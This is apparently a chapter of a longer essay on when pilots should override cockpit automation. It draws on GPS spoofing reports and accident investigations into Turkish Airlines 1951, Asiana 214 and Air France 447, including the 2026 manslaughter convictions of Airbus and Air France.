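OPSGROUP attributes nearly all spoofing to states involved in regional conflicts and found no example of a direct attack on a civil aircraft. Airliners receive signals meant for somebody else, so it is less likely that anyone designed the false positions to fool an airline crew, and many are therefore crude and easy to spot. Newspapers sometimes describe spoofing as hacking of airliners. The Irish Times' *You can no longer fully trust your onboard systems* (2025) reports that unidentified hackers had targeted Dutch pilots 983 times in ten months.

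### Catching a false position

Suppose an aircraft's position on the map jumps by 60 nautical miles between two updates one second apart. The groundspeed this implies is the distance divided by the time:

60 nautical miles ÷ (1/3,600 hour) = 216,000 knots

An airliner cruises at about 480 knots, and the jump implies a speed 450 times that. Even if the position took a full minute to move that far, the implied speed would be 3,600 knots. A pilot can see that this is impossible without doing the arithmetic, and a computer could check it many times a second. Large jumps are therefore a good argument for keeping a person aboard only until manufacturers have changed the equipment. OPSGROUP expected no quick or easy technical solution.

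If the same 60 miles builds up over an hour, the false signal adds only 60 knots, which could pass for a change in the wind. That is slightly slower than Flight 007's drift between NABIE and NEEVA. A speed limit in the software would not detect it, and CANSO warns that pilots may not realise at once that they are being spoofed when the aircraft drifts gently off course. Finding such an error requires comparing the position with an independent one. The inertial systems on Flight 007 were accurate to better than 2 nautical miles per hour of flight. After ten minutes, the false signal would be 10 miles out, while an inertial system of that quality, uncorrected by GPS, should be out by about a third of a mile.

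The crew can also check the aircraft's position against ground beacons, which give the distance and direction to a known place. But the flight management computer normally chooses and tunes beacons automatically, based on its estimate of the aircraft's position. CANSO notes that interference can disrupt this, so the pilots may have to select a beacon by hand. They can also ask a controller for the aircraft's radar position or for headings to fly. The controller needs a radar that detects the aircraft by reflection, because some surveillance systems only display the position that the aircraft transmits.

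OPSGROUP's guidance advises crews to hold a briefing before they enter a known spoofing area. The briefing covers where the interference will probably begin and end, which beacons are available, what equipment the crew may lose and what they would do if an engine failed during the interference. In the post *GPS spoofing*, Hytten, an official of Norway's aviation authority, passes on the recommendation to keep several sources of navigation, such as inertial systems. This is good advice only to the extent that the sources stay independent of each other.

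Crews who prepare in this way know roughly when to expect a bad value and what to compare it with. Albright had a similar advantage in 1993, when a ground beacon's signal appeared to be bent by about 20 degrees as he flew peacekeepers between two former Soviet countries. His crew routinely displayed inertial navigation on one side of the cockpit and raw beacon signals on the other, and they knew a hostile state might interfere with radio navigation. The inertial systems, charts and clear skies kept them on course. An unprepared crew in cloud, with GPS mixed into the inertial position, would have a much lower n.

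### When pilots learn to ignore a warning

OPSGROUP is most concerned about the ground proximity warning system, which is meant to prevent crews from flying a working aircraft into terrain. Modern versions compare the aircraft's position and altitude with a stored map of the ground ahead, so a false position near a mountain can trigger a command to pull up. OPSGROUP calls the number of false alerts "astounding". The system may also keep malfunctioning after GPS returns.

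CANSO describes a case from April 2024 in which pilots obeyed a terrain alert. Their aircraft was turning towards the runway at 1,800 feet, in good weather and with clearance to land, when the alert sounded. The crew broke off the approach and climbed to 6,500 feet without clearance or warning, although the published procedure stopped at 2,000 feet. No aircraft happened to be above them, and they later landed safely.

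Pilots who get enough false warnings may stop obeying warnings. In July 2024, OPSGROUP's *GPS Spoofing WorkGroup 2024* (2024) said that crews were "starting to get used to ignoring" warnings they had once always followed. CANSO also warns that pilots may ignore real warnings, and that a flood of other messages can hide faults unrelated to spoofing. About 70% of the nearly 2,000 crew members who answered OPSGROUP's survey rated their safety concern as very high or extreme, though people worried about spoofing were probably more likely to reply. In September 2024, according to The Wall Street Journal, aviation-safety officials said that spoofing had disrupted some flights but had not posed major safety risks. They were describing the record up to then, while OPSGROUP was worried about what pilots' new habits would lead to.

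Whether to obey a doubtful warning depends on what each mistake costs. Let q be the share of warnings that are real, and c the chance that a needless climb ends in a crash. If ignoring a real warning always leads to a crash, a crew that cannot tell the difference should climb whenever

q > (1 − q) × c

Even if spoofing became so common that only one warning in 1,000 was real, climbing would still be safer unless more than about one needless climb in 1,000 ended in a crash. The April 2024 climb was hazardous, but such climbs seem very unlikely to be that dangerous. Pilots who are near the ground and cannot see it clearly should therefore keep obeying the warning, even when they are almost sure it is false.

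At 35,000 feet, however, q is zero because no mountain is that high, so a pilot who dismisses a terrain warning there has made a sound reasonableness check. But a pilot who gets used to silencing the warning in cruise may also silence it on an approach through cloud, where a reasonableness check requires looking at the chart and the altitude. Most of the surge in 2024 came in summer, when crews in the affected regions could usually see the ground. OPSGROUP expected winter weather to increase the risk significantly.

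Spoofing thus adds to both sides of the first section's inequality. It raises f, since the false positions pass the machine's checks, and it can raise h, because a crew that overrides a correct terrain warning may crash a sound aircraft. Training that encourages pilots to distrust their displays could increase both n and h. Training them in which comparison to make in each phase of flight, and to obey terrain warnings at low altitude, would help more.

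Obeying warnings does not help a crew when no warning sounds. Coen George, vice-president of the Dutch airline pilots' association, told The Irish Times that missing warnings were as dangerous as false ones. If a spoofed signal places an aircraft over the sea when it is really descending towards a ridge, the stored map shows no high ground ahead and the system does not warn the crew. To catch the error, they would have to find their position some other way and check their altitude against the minimum safe altitude on their chart.

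## Turkish Airlines 1951 and Asiana 214: crews who misread the automation

The crews of Turkish Airlines 1951 in 2009 and Asiana 214 in 2013 had working airspeed displays but weren't watching them. For most of the approach, either crew could have saved the aircraft by adding thrust. Instead, both relied on the autothrottle to maintain speed and let it fall until they were too slow and too low to recover. The Turkish Airlines autothrottle was acting on a false height reading as the aircraft approached Amsterdam. On the Asiana flight into San Francisco, nothing had failed, and the pilot flying had turned off automatic speed control without realising it.

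### A height of −8 feet

Turkish Airlines 1951, a Boeing 737-800 from Istanbul, approached Amsterdam on 25 February 2009 with 135 people aboard. The first officer, who was flying, had flown about 4,000 hours in the air force but was new to the 737, so the captain was also his instructor. A third pilot sat behind them to point out anything they missed.

The aircraft had two radio altimeters, which measure height by timing a radio signal's trip to the ground and back. According to the Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol Airport, 25 February 2009* (2010), the left one began giving false heights shortly after take-off and showed −8 feet during the approach. That height is impossible, but the unit marked it as usable because it lay within the design range of −20 to 2,500 feet. The autothrottle used the left altimeter's reading and would switch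 to the right one only if the left one marked its data as failed.

The crew knew something was wrong with the altimeter. While the plane was still above 8,000 feet, the horn that warns pilots against landing with the wheels up sounded, and the captain said "radio altimeter". Later the left autopilot would not engage because it had stored the false height. Seventy-one seconds before the stall warning, the third pilot told the captain that they had a radio altimeter failure, and the captain acknowledged it.

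The pilots had spotted a false value that the automation had accepted, as the argument for override requires. Dekker's separate report for the Board, *Report of the Flight Crew Human Factors Investigation* (2009), explains why this didn't help them. (Sidney Dekker later co-authored *Wrong, Strong, and Silent*.) The crew were using the right-hand autopilot and the right-hand flight control computer, which had its own altimeter with a correct reading. Their manuals implied that the same computer also controlled the autothrottle. Nothing in a 737 pilot's training or documents explained that the autothrottle used the left-hand altimeter whichever autopilot was on. The Board agreed that the crew could not have worked out what the fault meant. Sullivan had been in a similar position on Qantas 72, when he stopped trusting unit 1's data but the flight control computers kept using them.

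### The last two minutes of Flight 1951

Aircraft normally fly level until they meet the glide path, a radio beam that slopes down to the runway at about three degrees, so they join it from below. The controller kept Flight 1951 at 2,000 feet and turned it towards the runway so late that it lined up only 5.5 nautical miles out, about 170 feet above the beam. To descend to the beam, the crew selected a descent rate of 1,400 feet per minute.

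This selection normally puts the autothrottle in a mode that holds the chosen speed. Instead, the autothrottle went into "retard flare", a mode that closes the thrust levers just before the wheels touch the runway. That mode requires a radio height below 27 feet, flaps extended beyond 12.5 degrees and an active speed mode, and the aircraft must not be holding a selected altitude or moving to one. The flaps were extended, the left altimeter supplied the false height, and the crew's selection ended the altitude hold.

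The autothrottle label on both pilots' displays changed to RETARD. The 737 shows the same word when the autothrottle closes the thrust levers for an ordinary descent, as it had done five minutes earlier. The table combines the Board's figures with Dekker's.

| Local time | Height (feet) | Speed (knots) | Automation and displays | Crew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:24:14 | 2,000 | 168 | Label changes to RETARD; thrust goes to idle | Start the descent to the glide path |
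| 10:24:46 | 1,300 | 169 | Autopilot joins the glide path | The captain talks to the tower |
| 10:25:04 | 1,000 | 160 | | The captain calls out the height |
| 10:25:10 | 900 | 158 | | Extend the flaps fully, then select 144 knots |
| 10:25:17 | About 800 | | | Begin the landing checklist |
| 10:25:23 | 750 | 144 | Speed drops below the target; autopilot raises the nose | Continue the checklist |
| Just before 10:25:47 | 500 | 110 | Frame of the speed display has been flashing since 126 knots | The third pilot tells the cabin crew to sit down |
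| 10:25:47 | 460 | 107 | Stick shaker starts | The first officer pushes the thrust levers; the captain takes over |
| 10:25:50 | About 420 | | Autothrottle off, levers at idle | |
| 10:25:56 | About 350 | | Aircraft has stalled | Set full thrust |

Idle thrust was appropriate for the first 70 seconds. The aircraft was above the glide path and faster than its landing speed, so the crew wanted to lose both height and speed, and the autothrottle seemed to be working as intended. If they had joined the beam from below, already near their target speed, the closed levers would probably have looked wrong much sooner. The Board noted that more than half of the approaches to that runway involved a similarly late turn. It said this was not inherently unsafe, but that controllers should have offered the turn to the crew and cleared them to a lower altitude.

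When the speed reached 144 knots, the thrust levers should have moved forward to hold it there, but they stayed at idle. The autopilot was following the glide path and had no control over thrust, so it kept raising the nose to make up for the lost lift.

The first officer reacted to the stick shaker at once, pushing the control column and thrust levers forward. But the captain took control at the same moment, which apparently interrupted him, and the autothrottle, still on, pulled the levers back to idle. One of the pilots then disconnected the autothrottle. The Board found that six more seconds passed before anyone set full thrust, though Dekker, writing ten months earlier, put this five seconds sooner. The Board said the aircraft would have kept flying if the crew had carried out the recovery procedure correctly and immediately. The aircraft hit a field 1.5 kilometres short of the runway,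 killing all three pilots, one member of the cabin crew and five passengers.

### The Board's finding and Dekker's

The Dutch Safety Board concluded that the faulty altimeter led the autothrottle to reduce thrust too soon. It attributed the stall to the crew, who did not monitor airspeed and pitch and then did not carry out the recovery correctly. It also pointed to the airline's rule that, in poor visibility, pilots who had not finished preparing to land by 1,000 feet had to go around (break off the approach and climb away). This crew started the landing checklist at about 800 feet.

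Dekker tried to explain why the pilots' actions made sense to them. He argued that the only signs of trouble were two things that did not happen. The aircraft did not stop slowing down, and the mode label did not change. He said people are bad at noticing when something does not happen, especially when a system has started out by doing what they expected. He distinguished between data that were physically available in the cockpit and data that busy people could realistically observe. During the critical seconds, the pilots were looking at the flap lever, the speed brakes, the landing gear lights and perhaps out of the window for the runway. He found no good evidence that the approach was rushed or that the crew had stopped working well together.

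Dekker is convincing about the altimeter. Among other oddities on the approach, the guidance bars disappeared from the captain's display and an amber speed-brake light came on, but by the Board's account only the word RETARD pointed to the autothrottle. His case is weaker on airspeed, because a pilot can see that 110 knots is far below 144 without knowing which altimeter feeds which computer. He also warns against judging the crew in hindsight, but the rule about 1,000 feet already existed. Airlines have such a rule so that pilots near the ground have nothing left to do except watch the aircraft, whatever goes wrong. The pilot and writer Albright complains that the Board treated the pilots as bystanders, though he adds that he supposes they were.

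### Asiana 214

Asiana 214, a Boeing 777 from Seoul, approached San Francisco on 6 July 2013 in weather good enough to land by eye. Lee Kang Kuk, the pilot flying, was training as a captain on the 777. The captain beside him was on his first flight as an instructor, and a third pilot was observing. The Los Angeles Times' *Asiana pilot says landing was ‘very stressful’ before crash* reports that Lee later told investigators that landing there manually was "very stressful" and that he could not admit to doubts when other pilots at the airline had done it.

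The NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014) describes how the crew lost automatic speed control. Five nautical miles from the runway, the aircraft was well above the normal three-degree path. To descend faster, Lee selected a mode called flight level change, which flies the aircraft to the altitude set on the panel. Less than a minute earlier, he had set that altitude to 3,000 feet for a possible go-around, and he had apparently forgotten it. The aircraft was below 3,000 feet, so it began to climb.

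Lee quickly disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This stopped the climb, but moving the levers by hand in that mode also switched the autothrottle to HOLD, in which it stays on but leaves the levers where the pilot put them and does not control speed. None of the three pilots noticed the change. Lee had not called out his selection of flight level change, and the instructor was probably busy with the flaps.

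The crew then came close to restoring speed control by accident. Each pilot's display had a flight director, which shows how to steer to follow the selected path. If both flight directors had been off at once, the autothrottle would have returned to its speed mode and held 137 knots. AIN's *Asiana 214* reports that the airline's visual approach procedures called for turning both off together, then switching the monitoring pilot's back on. The instructor followed this procedure only loosely, and the two were never off together.

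Bramble of the NTSB, quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, said Lee believed that the autothrottle would resume controlling the speed after he moved the levers. Lee also counted on a feature that activates the autothrottle if the aircraft gets too slow. That feature existed but did not work in HOLD. A trade article from Informa Markets explains that a fully disconnected autothrottle would have activated and added thrust, but one that was still connected and in HOLD would not. Jacobsen reports in *Pilot in Asiana crash was 'very concerned' about routine landing* that Lee told investigators he had thought the autothrottle was "always working".

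At 500 feet, the speed had just reached the correct 137 knots, so a quick glance would have been reassuring. But it was falling fast, the thrust was at idle, and the aircraft was descending at about 1,200 feet per minute when about 700 would have kept it on the path. Asiana's rules required a go-around. At that rate of descent, the crew had about 15 seconds before reaching 200 feet, roughly where they realised they were low and slow. They did not begin a go-around until the aircraft was below 100 feet and could no longer perform one. Its tail hit the seawall and broke off. Three of the 291 passengers died.

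In its probable cause, the NTSB cited four errors by the crew. They mismanaged the descent, Lee unintentionally turned off automatic speed control, they did not monitor the airspeed adequately, and they were late to go around after realizing they were low and slow. Among the contributing factors, the board listed the complexity of the autothrottle and autopilot, which Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training described inadequately, making mode errors more likely. It wanted a simpler design as well as better training.

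Asiana accepted that its pilots had failed to maintain speed and to abandon the landing, but argued that the 777 should have kept protecting its speed in HOLD. KQED reports that American and European regulators had already warned Boeing about the problem. Investigators found gaps in understanding like Lee's among other Asiana pilots, and Robert Sumwalt, then a board member, said that some other pilots had found the throttle confusing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Asiana pilots failed to monitor airspeed and altitude, NTSB says* (2014). However, Boeing had been delivering 777s with automatic throttles for 18 years, so many crews had managed with the same logic.

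### A wrong machine and a misunderstood one

Mode confusion developed in much the same way on both flights. A pilot made an input to change the descent or stop a climb, and it also changed the autothrottle's mode. The new mode label appeared while the crew were busy. At first the new mode kept thrust low, as they wanted, so the aircraft's behaviour didn't contradict their understanding of it. The error mattered only when the autothrottle should have added thrust and didn't. The crew of Korean Air Lines 007 may have had a similar problem, since an aircraft holding a heading can start out very close to its route.

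The two crews still failed in different ways. In Amsterdam the automation was using a false height, which a pilot or a computer could have detected by comparing the two altimeters. The flight belongs on the left side of the first section's inequality, as a dangerous fault that passed the machine's checks. The crew noticed the false height but not what the autothrottle was doing with it, so a good value of n for noticing the height error would be weak evidence that a crew would notice the autothrottle's response.

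Comparing sensors could not have helped in San Francisco, because they were all correct. The autothrottle worked as designed, but the pilot did not understand the design. The crash therefore counts toward h rather than f, because Lee overrode automation that was working properly and so removed the speed control he needed. He was right to stop the climb, though, so h has to include justified overrides that have side effects the pilot doesn't know about, as well as needless ones.

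Those side effects can be hard to predict. The autothrottles on these two aircraft responded differently to nearly the same action. When Lee moved the thrust levers by hand, the 777's autothrottle stopped controlling speed and did not resume, although he needed it to. When the Turkish first officer moved his, the 737's autothrottle moved them back, and the crew needed them to stay where he had put them.

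### Whether displays and training are to blame

A defender of override can reply that neither crash counts against human authority. The pilots had full authority over the thrust until the end, but they lacked a clear display and a correct understanding of the system, both of which manufacturers and airlines can provide.

Other flights support this reply. Boeing's records, which the Dutch Safety Board reproduces, contain 12 reports up to July 2009 of a false height triggering retard flare on 737s of this generation. If Flight 1951 is one of them, the other 11 crews apparently coped. The accident aircraft had also gone into the mode on two recent flights, and those crews landed safely and reported nothing. So n for this fault was probably quite high.

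A better warning might also have been enough in Amsterdam. The speed fell from 144 knots to 107 in 24 seconds, about 1.5 knots per second. At that rate it passed 126 knots, where the frame of the speed display began to flash, about 12 seconds before the stick shaker warned of a stall. If a horn had sounded at 126 knots and the crew had taken the same nine seconds to set full thrust, the levers would have been forward three seconds before the stick shaker. The Board recommended that Boeing and the regulators assess an audible low-speed warning. The NTSB wanted an alert for the approach that took into account height and the time engines need to respond. The 777 had a low-speed alert, but its designers had intended it for cruise.

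A horn would probably help more than extra labels, because both aircraft already displayed the mode. Training also has limits. The Turkish captain had nearly 11,000 hours on the 737, and Dekker argued that if that much experience did not protect a crew, few airlines could feel safe. Training may even have contributed to the Asiana crash. According to Informa Markets, an instructor had shown the captain the wake-up feature in a simulator, and it "astonished" him, but neither the training nor the manuals mentioned the exception for HOLD. A pilot who had never heard of the feature might have watched the speed more closely.

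The NTSB put more weight on practice. Asiana encouraged its pilots to use all the automation and did not encourage manual flying on passenger flights. The board thought that with more manual flying in training, Lee would most likely have noticed the falling speed and added power. Its slides, *Operational Factors*, describe him as experienced but lacking critical flying skills. This fits the concern in the first section that pilots who always use the autothrottle stop scanning the speed. It also means that n changes with practice. The autothrottle lowers n by controlling the speed well on nearly every flight. Regular practice should raise it again, though it would mean more work for the crew on the flights where they practise.

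The reply shows that taking authority away from these pilots would have been pointless, since in Amsterdam it would have given final control to an autothrottle acting on a false height. But a pilot may not be the best remedy. A system that can sound a horn at low speed can usually add thrust as well, and the 777 already did so in other modes. On the 737, such a function would have needed a source other than the left altimeter, since retard flare switches off the normal speed protection. A pilot who doubts the altimeter has the advantage of being able to act on the airspeed alone, but only if he or she is looking at it.

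Relying on pilots to step in can also delay a repair, as it did with MCAS. In 2004 Boeing reviewed two cases of unwanted retard flare and decided they were not a safety problem, partly because pilots had enough warnings to intervene. That year it told operators not to use the associated autothrottle for an approach if a radio altimeter was not working before departure, but it gave crews no procedure for a failure in flight. After the crash, Boeing said a checklist would be impractical because no alert identified the fault and the right response differed between aircraft.

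From 2006, Boeing installed software in new 737s that compared the two altimeters and blocked retard flare if their readings differed by more than 20 feet. About 1,200 older aircraft, including the one that crashed, could not use it. The Board's tests showed that the software did not always prevent unwanted retard flare, and that the newer autothrottle could act on heights the altimeter had marked as unusable. After the crash, Boeing said it would look into adding a comparison to the older type.

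## Air France 447: the automation hands control back

At Amsterdam and San Francisco, the autothrottle stayed connected and the pilots wrongly trusted it. On Air France 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris in the early hours of 1 June 2009, the automation detected within about two seconds that its speed data were wrong, and it disconnected. The aircraft was cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic, and its engines and control surfaces were working normally. All the displays showed correct speeds again about a minute later, but by then the pilots had stalled the aircraft. It hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people aboard.

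### Ice in the speed probes

An airliner works out its airspeed from two pressures. A Pitot probe, a heated tube that faces forwards, takes in the oncoming air and measures total pressure. Sensors on the fuselage measure static pressure, that of the surrounding air. The faster the aircraft flies, the larger the ratio between them:

total pressure ÷ static pressure = (1 + 0.2M²)^3.5

M is the Mach number, the aircraft's speed as a fraction of the speed of sound. The ratio rises from about 1.06 at Mach 0.3 to about 1.52 at Mach 0.8, so a drop in pressure inside the probe makes the aircraft seem slower than it is.

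According to the BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), ice crystals bounce off the outside of a pitot probe but can block its tube by entering faster than the heater melts them. In the report's example, an A330 flying at 272 knots would show 97 knots. The blockage usually clears within a minute or two.

The icing certification standard covered supercooled water droplets at altitudes up to 30,000 feet and temperatures down to −40 °C. From 1995, Airbus set stricter tests that included ice crystals, but no wind tunnel could reproduce all the conditions a crew might meet.

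### What the computers gave up

The A330 has three Pitot probes, each feeding its own air-data unit. All three flew through the same cloud, so they shared a fault of the kind that voting among the units can miss. But the probes did not freeze at exactly the same moment, and the flight control computers detected the fault by also checking how fast the agreed speed changed. If it fell by more than 30 knots in one second, they stopped relying on it. This check was sound because such a fall would need a deceleration of about 1.6 g, which an airliner in cruise cannot produce.

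The autopilot disconnected because it no longer had the minimum of two valid air-data units it needs. The flight controls changed from normal to alternate law, which removed the hard limit that prevents a stall. The stick now also moved the roll controls directly, so the aircraft responded differently from what the pilot was used to. A few seconds later the third probe froze and the automatic thrust disconnected, leaving the engines locked at their current setting.

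Disconnecting the autopilot was defensible, because Qantas 72 had dived eight months earlier when its computers kept using a false value. But on Air France 447 the computers detected only that the airspeed readings were unreliable, and the pilots had to work out how to fly without those readings.

### From disconnection to impact

The captain had left to rest about eight minutes earlier. The pilot flying, in the right-hand seat, was 32 and had 2,936 flight hours. The other copilot was 37 and had 6,547. The table follows the BEA's chronology.

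| Minutes and seconds after disconnection | The aircraft | The crew |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | Rolls right; the left speed display soon drops from about 275 knots to 60 | The pilot flying takes control and pulls the nose up |
| 0:05 to 0:08 | Two very short stall warnings | |
| 0:11 | The nose is rising towards 11° | The other pilot says they have lost the speeds, and later asks him several times to descend |
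| 0:31 | Near 37,000 feet and climbing; the left speed display is correct again, at 223 knots | The pilot flying has lowered the nose somewhat |
| 0:46 | Continuous stall warning begins; angle of attack about 6° | He sets take-off thrust and pulls back |
| About 1:01 | The other speed displays are correct again, at 185 knots; height soon peaks at about 38,000 feet | He keeps pulling |
| 1:32 | | The other pilot takes control, but the pilot flying takes it back almost at once |
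| About 1:37 | About 35,000 feet, falling at 10,000 feet per minute; angle of attack over 40°; the stall warning soon stops | The captain returns |
| 1:57 | Engines at idle | The pilot flying says he has no displays; about 15 seconds later he lowers the nose and the warning returns |
| About 3:42 | Below 10,000 feet | Both pilots move their sticks at once |
| 4:23 | The recording ends, with the nose 16° up | |

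The climb slowed the aircraft, which had little speed to lose. In cruise at Mach 0.8, the stall warning speed is only about 40 knots below the cruising speed. While the pilot kept pulling back, the automatic trim moved the stabiliser from 3 to 13 degrees nose-up, where it stayed until impact.

The pilots may have found the final attitude hard to interpret, because the nose was 16 degrees above the horizon and the display resembled that of a climbing aircraft. But the A330 was descending at an angle of about 45 degrees, with a ground speed of 107 knots and a descent rate of nearly 11,000 feet a minute.

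### Flying without a speed display

A pilot can fly safely without knowing the airspeed, because an aircraft of a given weight reaches a predictable speed at a given attitude and thrust. The A330's attitude display uses gyroscopes, which still work when ice blocks the probes. Under an Airbus procedure based on this, the crew were to work from memory to turn off the autopilot, automatic thrust and flight directors, raise the nose to 5 degrees and set a prescribed thrust. Once the flight path was stable, they would look up more exact values in a handbook.

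The BEA simulated the flight without the pilot's inputs until 49 seconds after the autopilot disconnected. The simulated aircraft slowly rolled to the left, but its pitch and altitude changed little. During that time, a pilot needed to keep the wings level but could otherwise have left the controls nearly alone.

The crew never started the procedure, so the flight directors stayed on. Their steering bars disappeared when the computers rejected the speeds and came back whenever two speeds agreed. For ten seconds during the climb, the flight directors' target was a climb rate of 6,000 feet per minute, and later it was 1,400. A pilot who followed the bars would have kept the nose up, though the recordings cannot prove that this pilot followed them.

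### A stall warning that stopped during the stall

The stall warning depends on the angle-of-attack vanes, which are unreliable in weak airflow. To prevent false warnings, the software treated all their readings as invalid when all three measured speeds were below 60 knots. But deep in the stall, the air met the aircraft so steeply from below that the probes measured almost no speed, so the software rejected a correct angle of more than 40 degrees.

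About two minutes after the autopilot disconnected, the pilot flying lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do. The airflow improved, the airspeed readings became valid again and the stall warning came back. A pilot could easily conclude that lowering the nose had caused the stall.

This probably made recovery harder, but it cannot explain how the stall began, because the warning had already sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The pattern also had exceptions, since two of the ten later returns of the warning counted by the BEA coincided with the pilot pulling back.

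Ice had interfered with the stall warning from the start. The warning triggers at a lower angle of attack at high speed, so when all three speed readings were too low, the computer raised the threshold to about 10 degrees. The first warning lasted less than a second, although the BEA calculated that it should have lasted about five. It was genuine at that moment, but the crew had reason to dismiss such a brief sound as another false indication.

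### Surprise, training and displays

The BEA concluded that the crew did not connect the loss of speed data with the procedure for it, and never recognised the stall. It said that if designers rely on a crew to handle a sudden failure, the signs have to be hard to miss and point quickly to the right procedure, the pilots must have practised the first actions until they are automatic, and nothing in the cockpit should suggest a different response.

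Those conditions were largely absent. The other copilot understood within 11 seconds that they had lost the speed readings, then read the fault messages aloud in a disorganised way. The screen held seven lines, so lower-priority messages could be hidden. As on Qantas 72, the pilots had no display of the angle of attack. When the speed readings recovered, the arrow that predicts speed could briefly have shown a strong acceleration, around the time of the continuous stall warning.

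That arrow could have misled a pilot who was worried about flying too fast. Pilots learn that overspeed is a serious danger. In December 2008, Airbus told airlines that crews could confuse the shaking of a low-speed stall with high-speed buffet, but it left out that its fly-by-wire aircraft don't experience high-speed buffet.

All three pilots had practised losing their airspeed readings in a simulator during the 2008–09 training season, but at low altitude. Air France pilots told investigators that the exercise involved little or no surprise and that they expected to use the emergency procedure. Researchers have measured both startle and the loss of manual flying skill, and both probably made a real failure at night harder to handle.

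Pilots had even less training in stalls. They saw the approach to a stall at low altitude when they first qualified on an Airbus, and did not review it in recurrent training. Simulators lacked the test-flight data to reproduce a full stall accurately. The procedure was to add full thrust and reduce the angle of attack at the same time, with little loss of height. The pilot flying added the thrust, but at nearly 38,000 feet the engines could produce little extra, and only lowering the nose could have ended the stall.

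Airbus's training manual had stated that the protections made training in recovery from unusual attitudes unnecessary. That was reasonable only while the protections were working. A protection that lowers f in the first section's inequality can also lower d and a by discouraging practice.

### The crews who landed

Other crews had faced the same handover. The BEA had recorded data and crew reports for 13 flights on which an A330 or A340 lost reliable airspeed in cruise. The autopilot disconnected on all of them. The longest continuous loss of speed data lasted 3 minutes and 20 seconds, nearly seven times as long as the false reading on Air France 447's left display. All 13 aircraft stayed within their limits, and every crew later got the autopilot and automatic thrust back.

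The records showed no sign that any of these crews had carried out the unreliable-airspeed procedure, even its memory items. Four crews did not identify the problem correctly. In a wider set of 17 events, some pilots said they had not used the procedure because they were certain the speeds were wrong, and so did not think "unreliable" applied. The successful crews mostly kept the aircraft near its cruise attitude or descended. Stall warnings sounded on nine flights, and on five of those the crew deliberately descended afterwards.

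A TAM flight in November 2003, which the BEA considered separately because it had no crew report, came closer to disaster. When the autopilot disconnected, both pilots pulled back on their sticks, one of them all the way. The aircraft's nose-up pitch reached 13 degrees and its angle of attack reached 10 degrees. But when the stall warning sounded, the pilots pushed forward strongly, and the aircraft's altitude varied by less than 600 feet.

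Counting this flight and Air France 447, one of 15 known handovers ended in a crash. The true failure rate could be much lower, because a fatal crash is certain to enter such a list, while an uneventful loss of airspeed readings may go unreported. The BEA also knew of other events that it could not study for lack of data. Many crews did take over, without following the procedure, which counts against citing Air France 447 as proof that pilots cannot.

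A run of safe landings, however, is limited evidence that a crash is unlikely. In December 2008, Airbus presented EASA, the European aviation regulator, with 17 cases of blocked probes on its long-range aircraft, none of which had ended in a crash. Even if one such event in ten ended in a crash, the chance of 17 in a row without one would be about one in six (0.9¹⁷ ≈ 0.17). The number of events was also rising, with nine of the 17 in 2008.

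### The rating and the criminal case

Airbus classed a sudden loss of several speed indications as "major", a rating that, like Boeing's for MCAS, relied on pilots to handle the failure. Airbus assumed that crews would be trained in the procedure, but the flights described above suggest that they rarely used it. Airbus kept the rating after each new incident because the systems had behaved as designed.

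A better probe was available. Airbus had recommended it in 2007 as less prone to icing, but dropped that claim from its bulletin the following year. After two incidents, the airline Air Caraïbes decided to replace the probes on all its A330s. On 30 March 2009, two months before the crash, EASA concluded that the situation did not justify requiring the change.

French courts spent years deciding whether such decisions amounted to manslaughter. Investigating judges dropped the case against Airbus and Air France in 2019, but an appeal panel sent it to trial in 2021. The trial court acquitted both companies in April 2023. Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026) reports that the court found acts of "imprudence" but no indisputable causal link with the accident. The Standard's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* reports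 that prosecutors had asked for the charges to be dropped but then appealed against the acquittal.

On 21 May 2026, the Cour d'appel de Paris (2026) convicted both companies of involuntary manslaughter and fined each €225,000, the maximum. Its list of faults, Cour d'appel de Paris' *Les fautes retenues* (2026), names four by Airbus:

- It did not provide a message explaining the fault within the first seconds.
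- It had not introduced a dedicated stall recovery procedure before the accident.
- It underrated the failure, which kept EASA from ordering corrective action.
- It was slow to inform airlines.

Air France's faults were inadequate training and a failure to learn from its own crews' incidents in 2008 and 2009. The court held that each fault contributed indirectly but certainly to the deaths. It rejected the defence that the pilots' errors had broken the chain of causation. The Standard quotes the presiding judge, Sylvie Madec, as saying the lower court had ignored the causal chain within which the pilots acted.

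Press reports also quote the court as holding the companies "solely and entirely responsible". That is hard to reconcile with a contribution the court calls indirect, unless the phrase refers only to legal responsibility and not to what happened in the cockpit. In *Crash du vol AF447*, the pilots' union SNPL makes the narrower claim that the crew should not bear the responsibility alone.

The BEA's evidence supports the court's finding on training, since many crews neglected the procedure. The finding of fault over the missing message is less convincing. The message might have directed the pilots to the right checklist, but one of them had announced the loss of the speed readings within 11 seconds. A new stall procedure would have helped only if they had recognised the stall, and the existing one already required them to reduce the angle of attack.

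Airbus (2026) objects that the judgment contradicts the 2019 dismissal and the position prosecutors had taken. Both companies said they would appeal, according to Associated Press' *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing* (2026). Khaleej Times' *Airbus, Air France found guilty of manslaughter over Atlantic crash* (2026) notes that further appeals would deal with questions of law and no longer with events in the cockpit.

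### Alternatives to an immediate handover

One alternative is to calculate a substitute speed from instruments that still work. In level flight, lift equals weight, which the BEA writes as m·g = K·Ps·Cl·M². Here m·g is the aircraft's weight, K a constant for the aircraft, Ps the static pressure and Cl the lift coefficient, which depends on the angle of attack. Rearranged, this gives a synthetic Mach number that does not need a Pitot probe:

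M = √(m·g ÷ (K·Ps·Cl))

The accuracy of the result depends on the angle-of-attack vanes. One degree of angle of attack corresponds to about 25 knots in cruise, compared with 5 knots near the ground, so a one-degree error in cruise would take up more than half of the 40-knot margin above the stall warning. A false vane reading, as on Qantas 72 or the 737 MAX, would also produce a false speed. A computer could instead estimate airspeed by combining the inertial ground speed with the wind measured just before the failure. After the accident, the BEA used ground speed, wind and temperature to reconstruct the Mach number, and the reconstruction agreed well with the recorded values.

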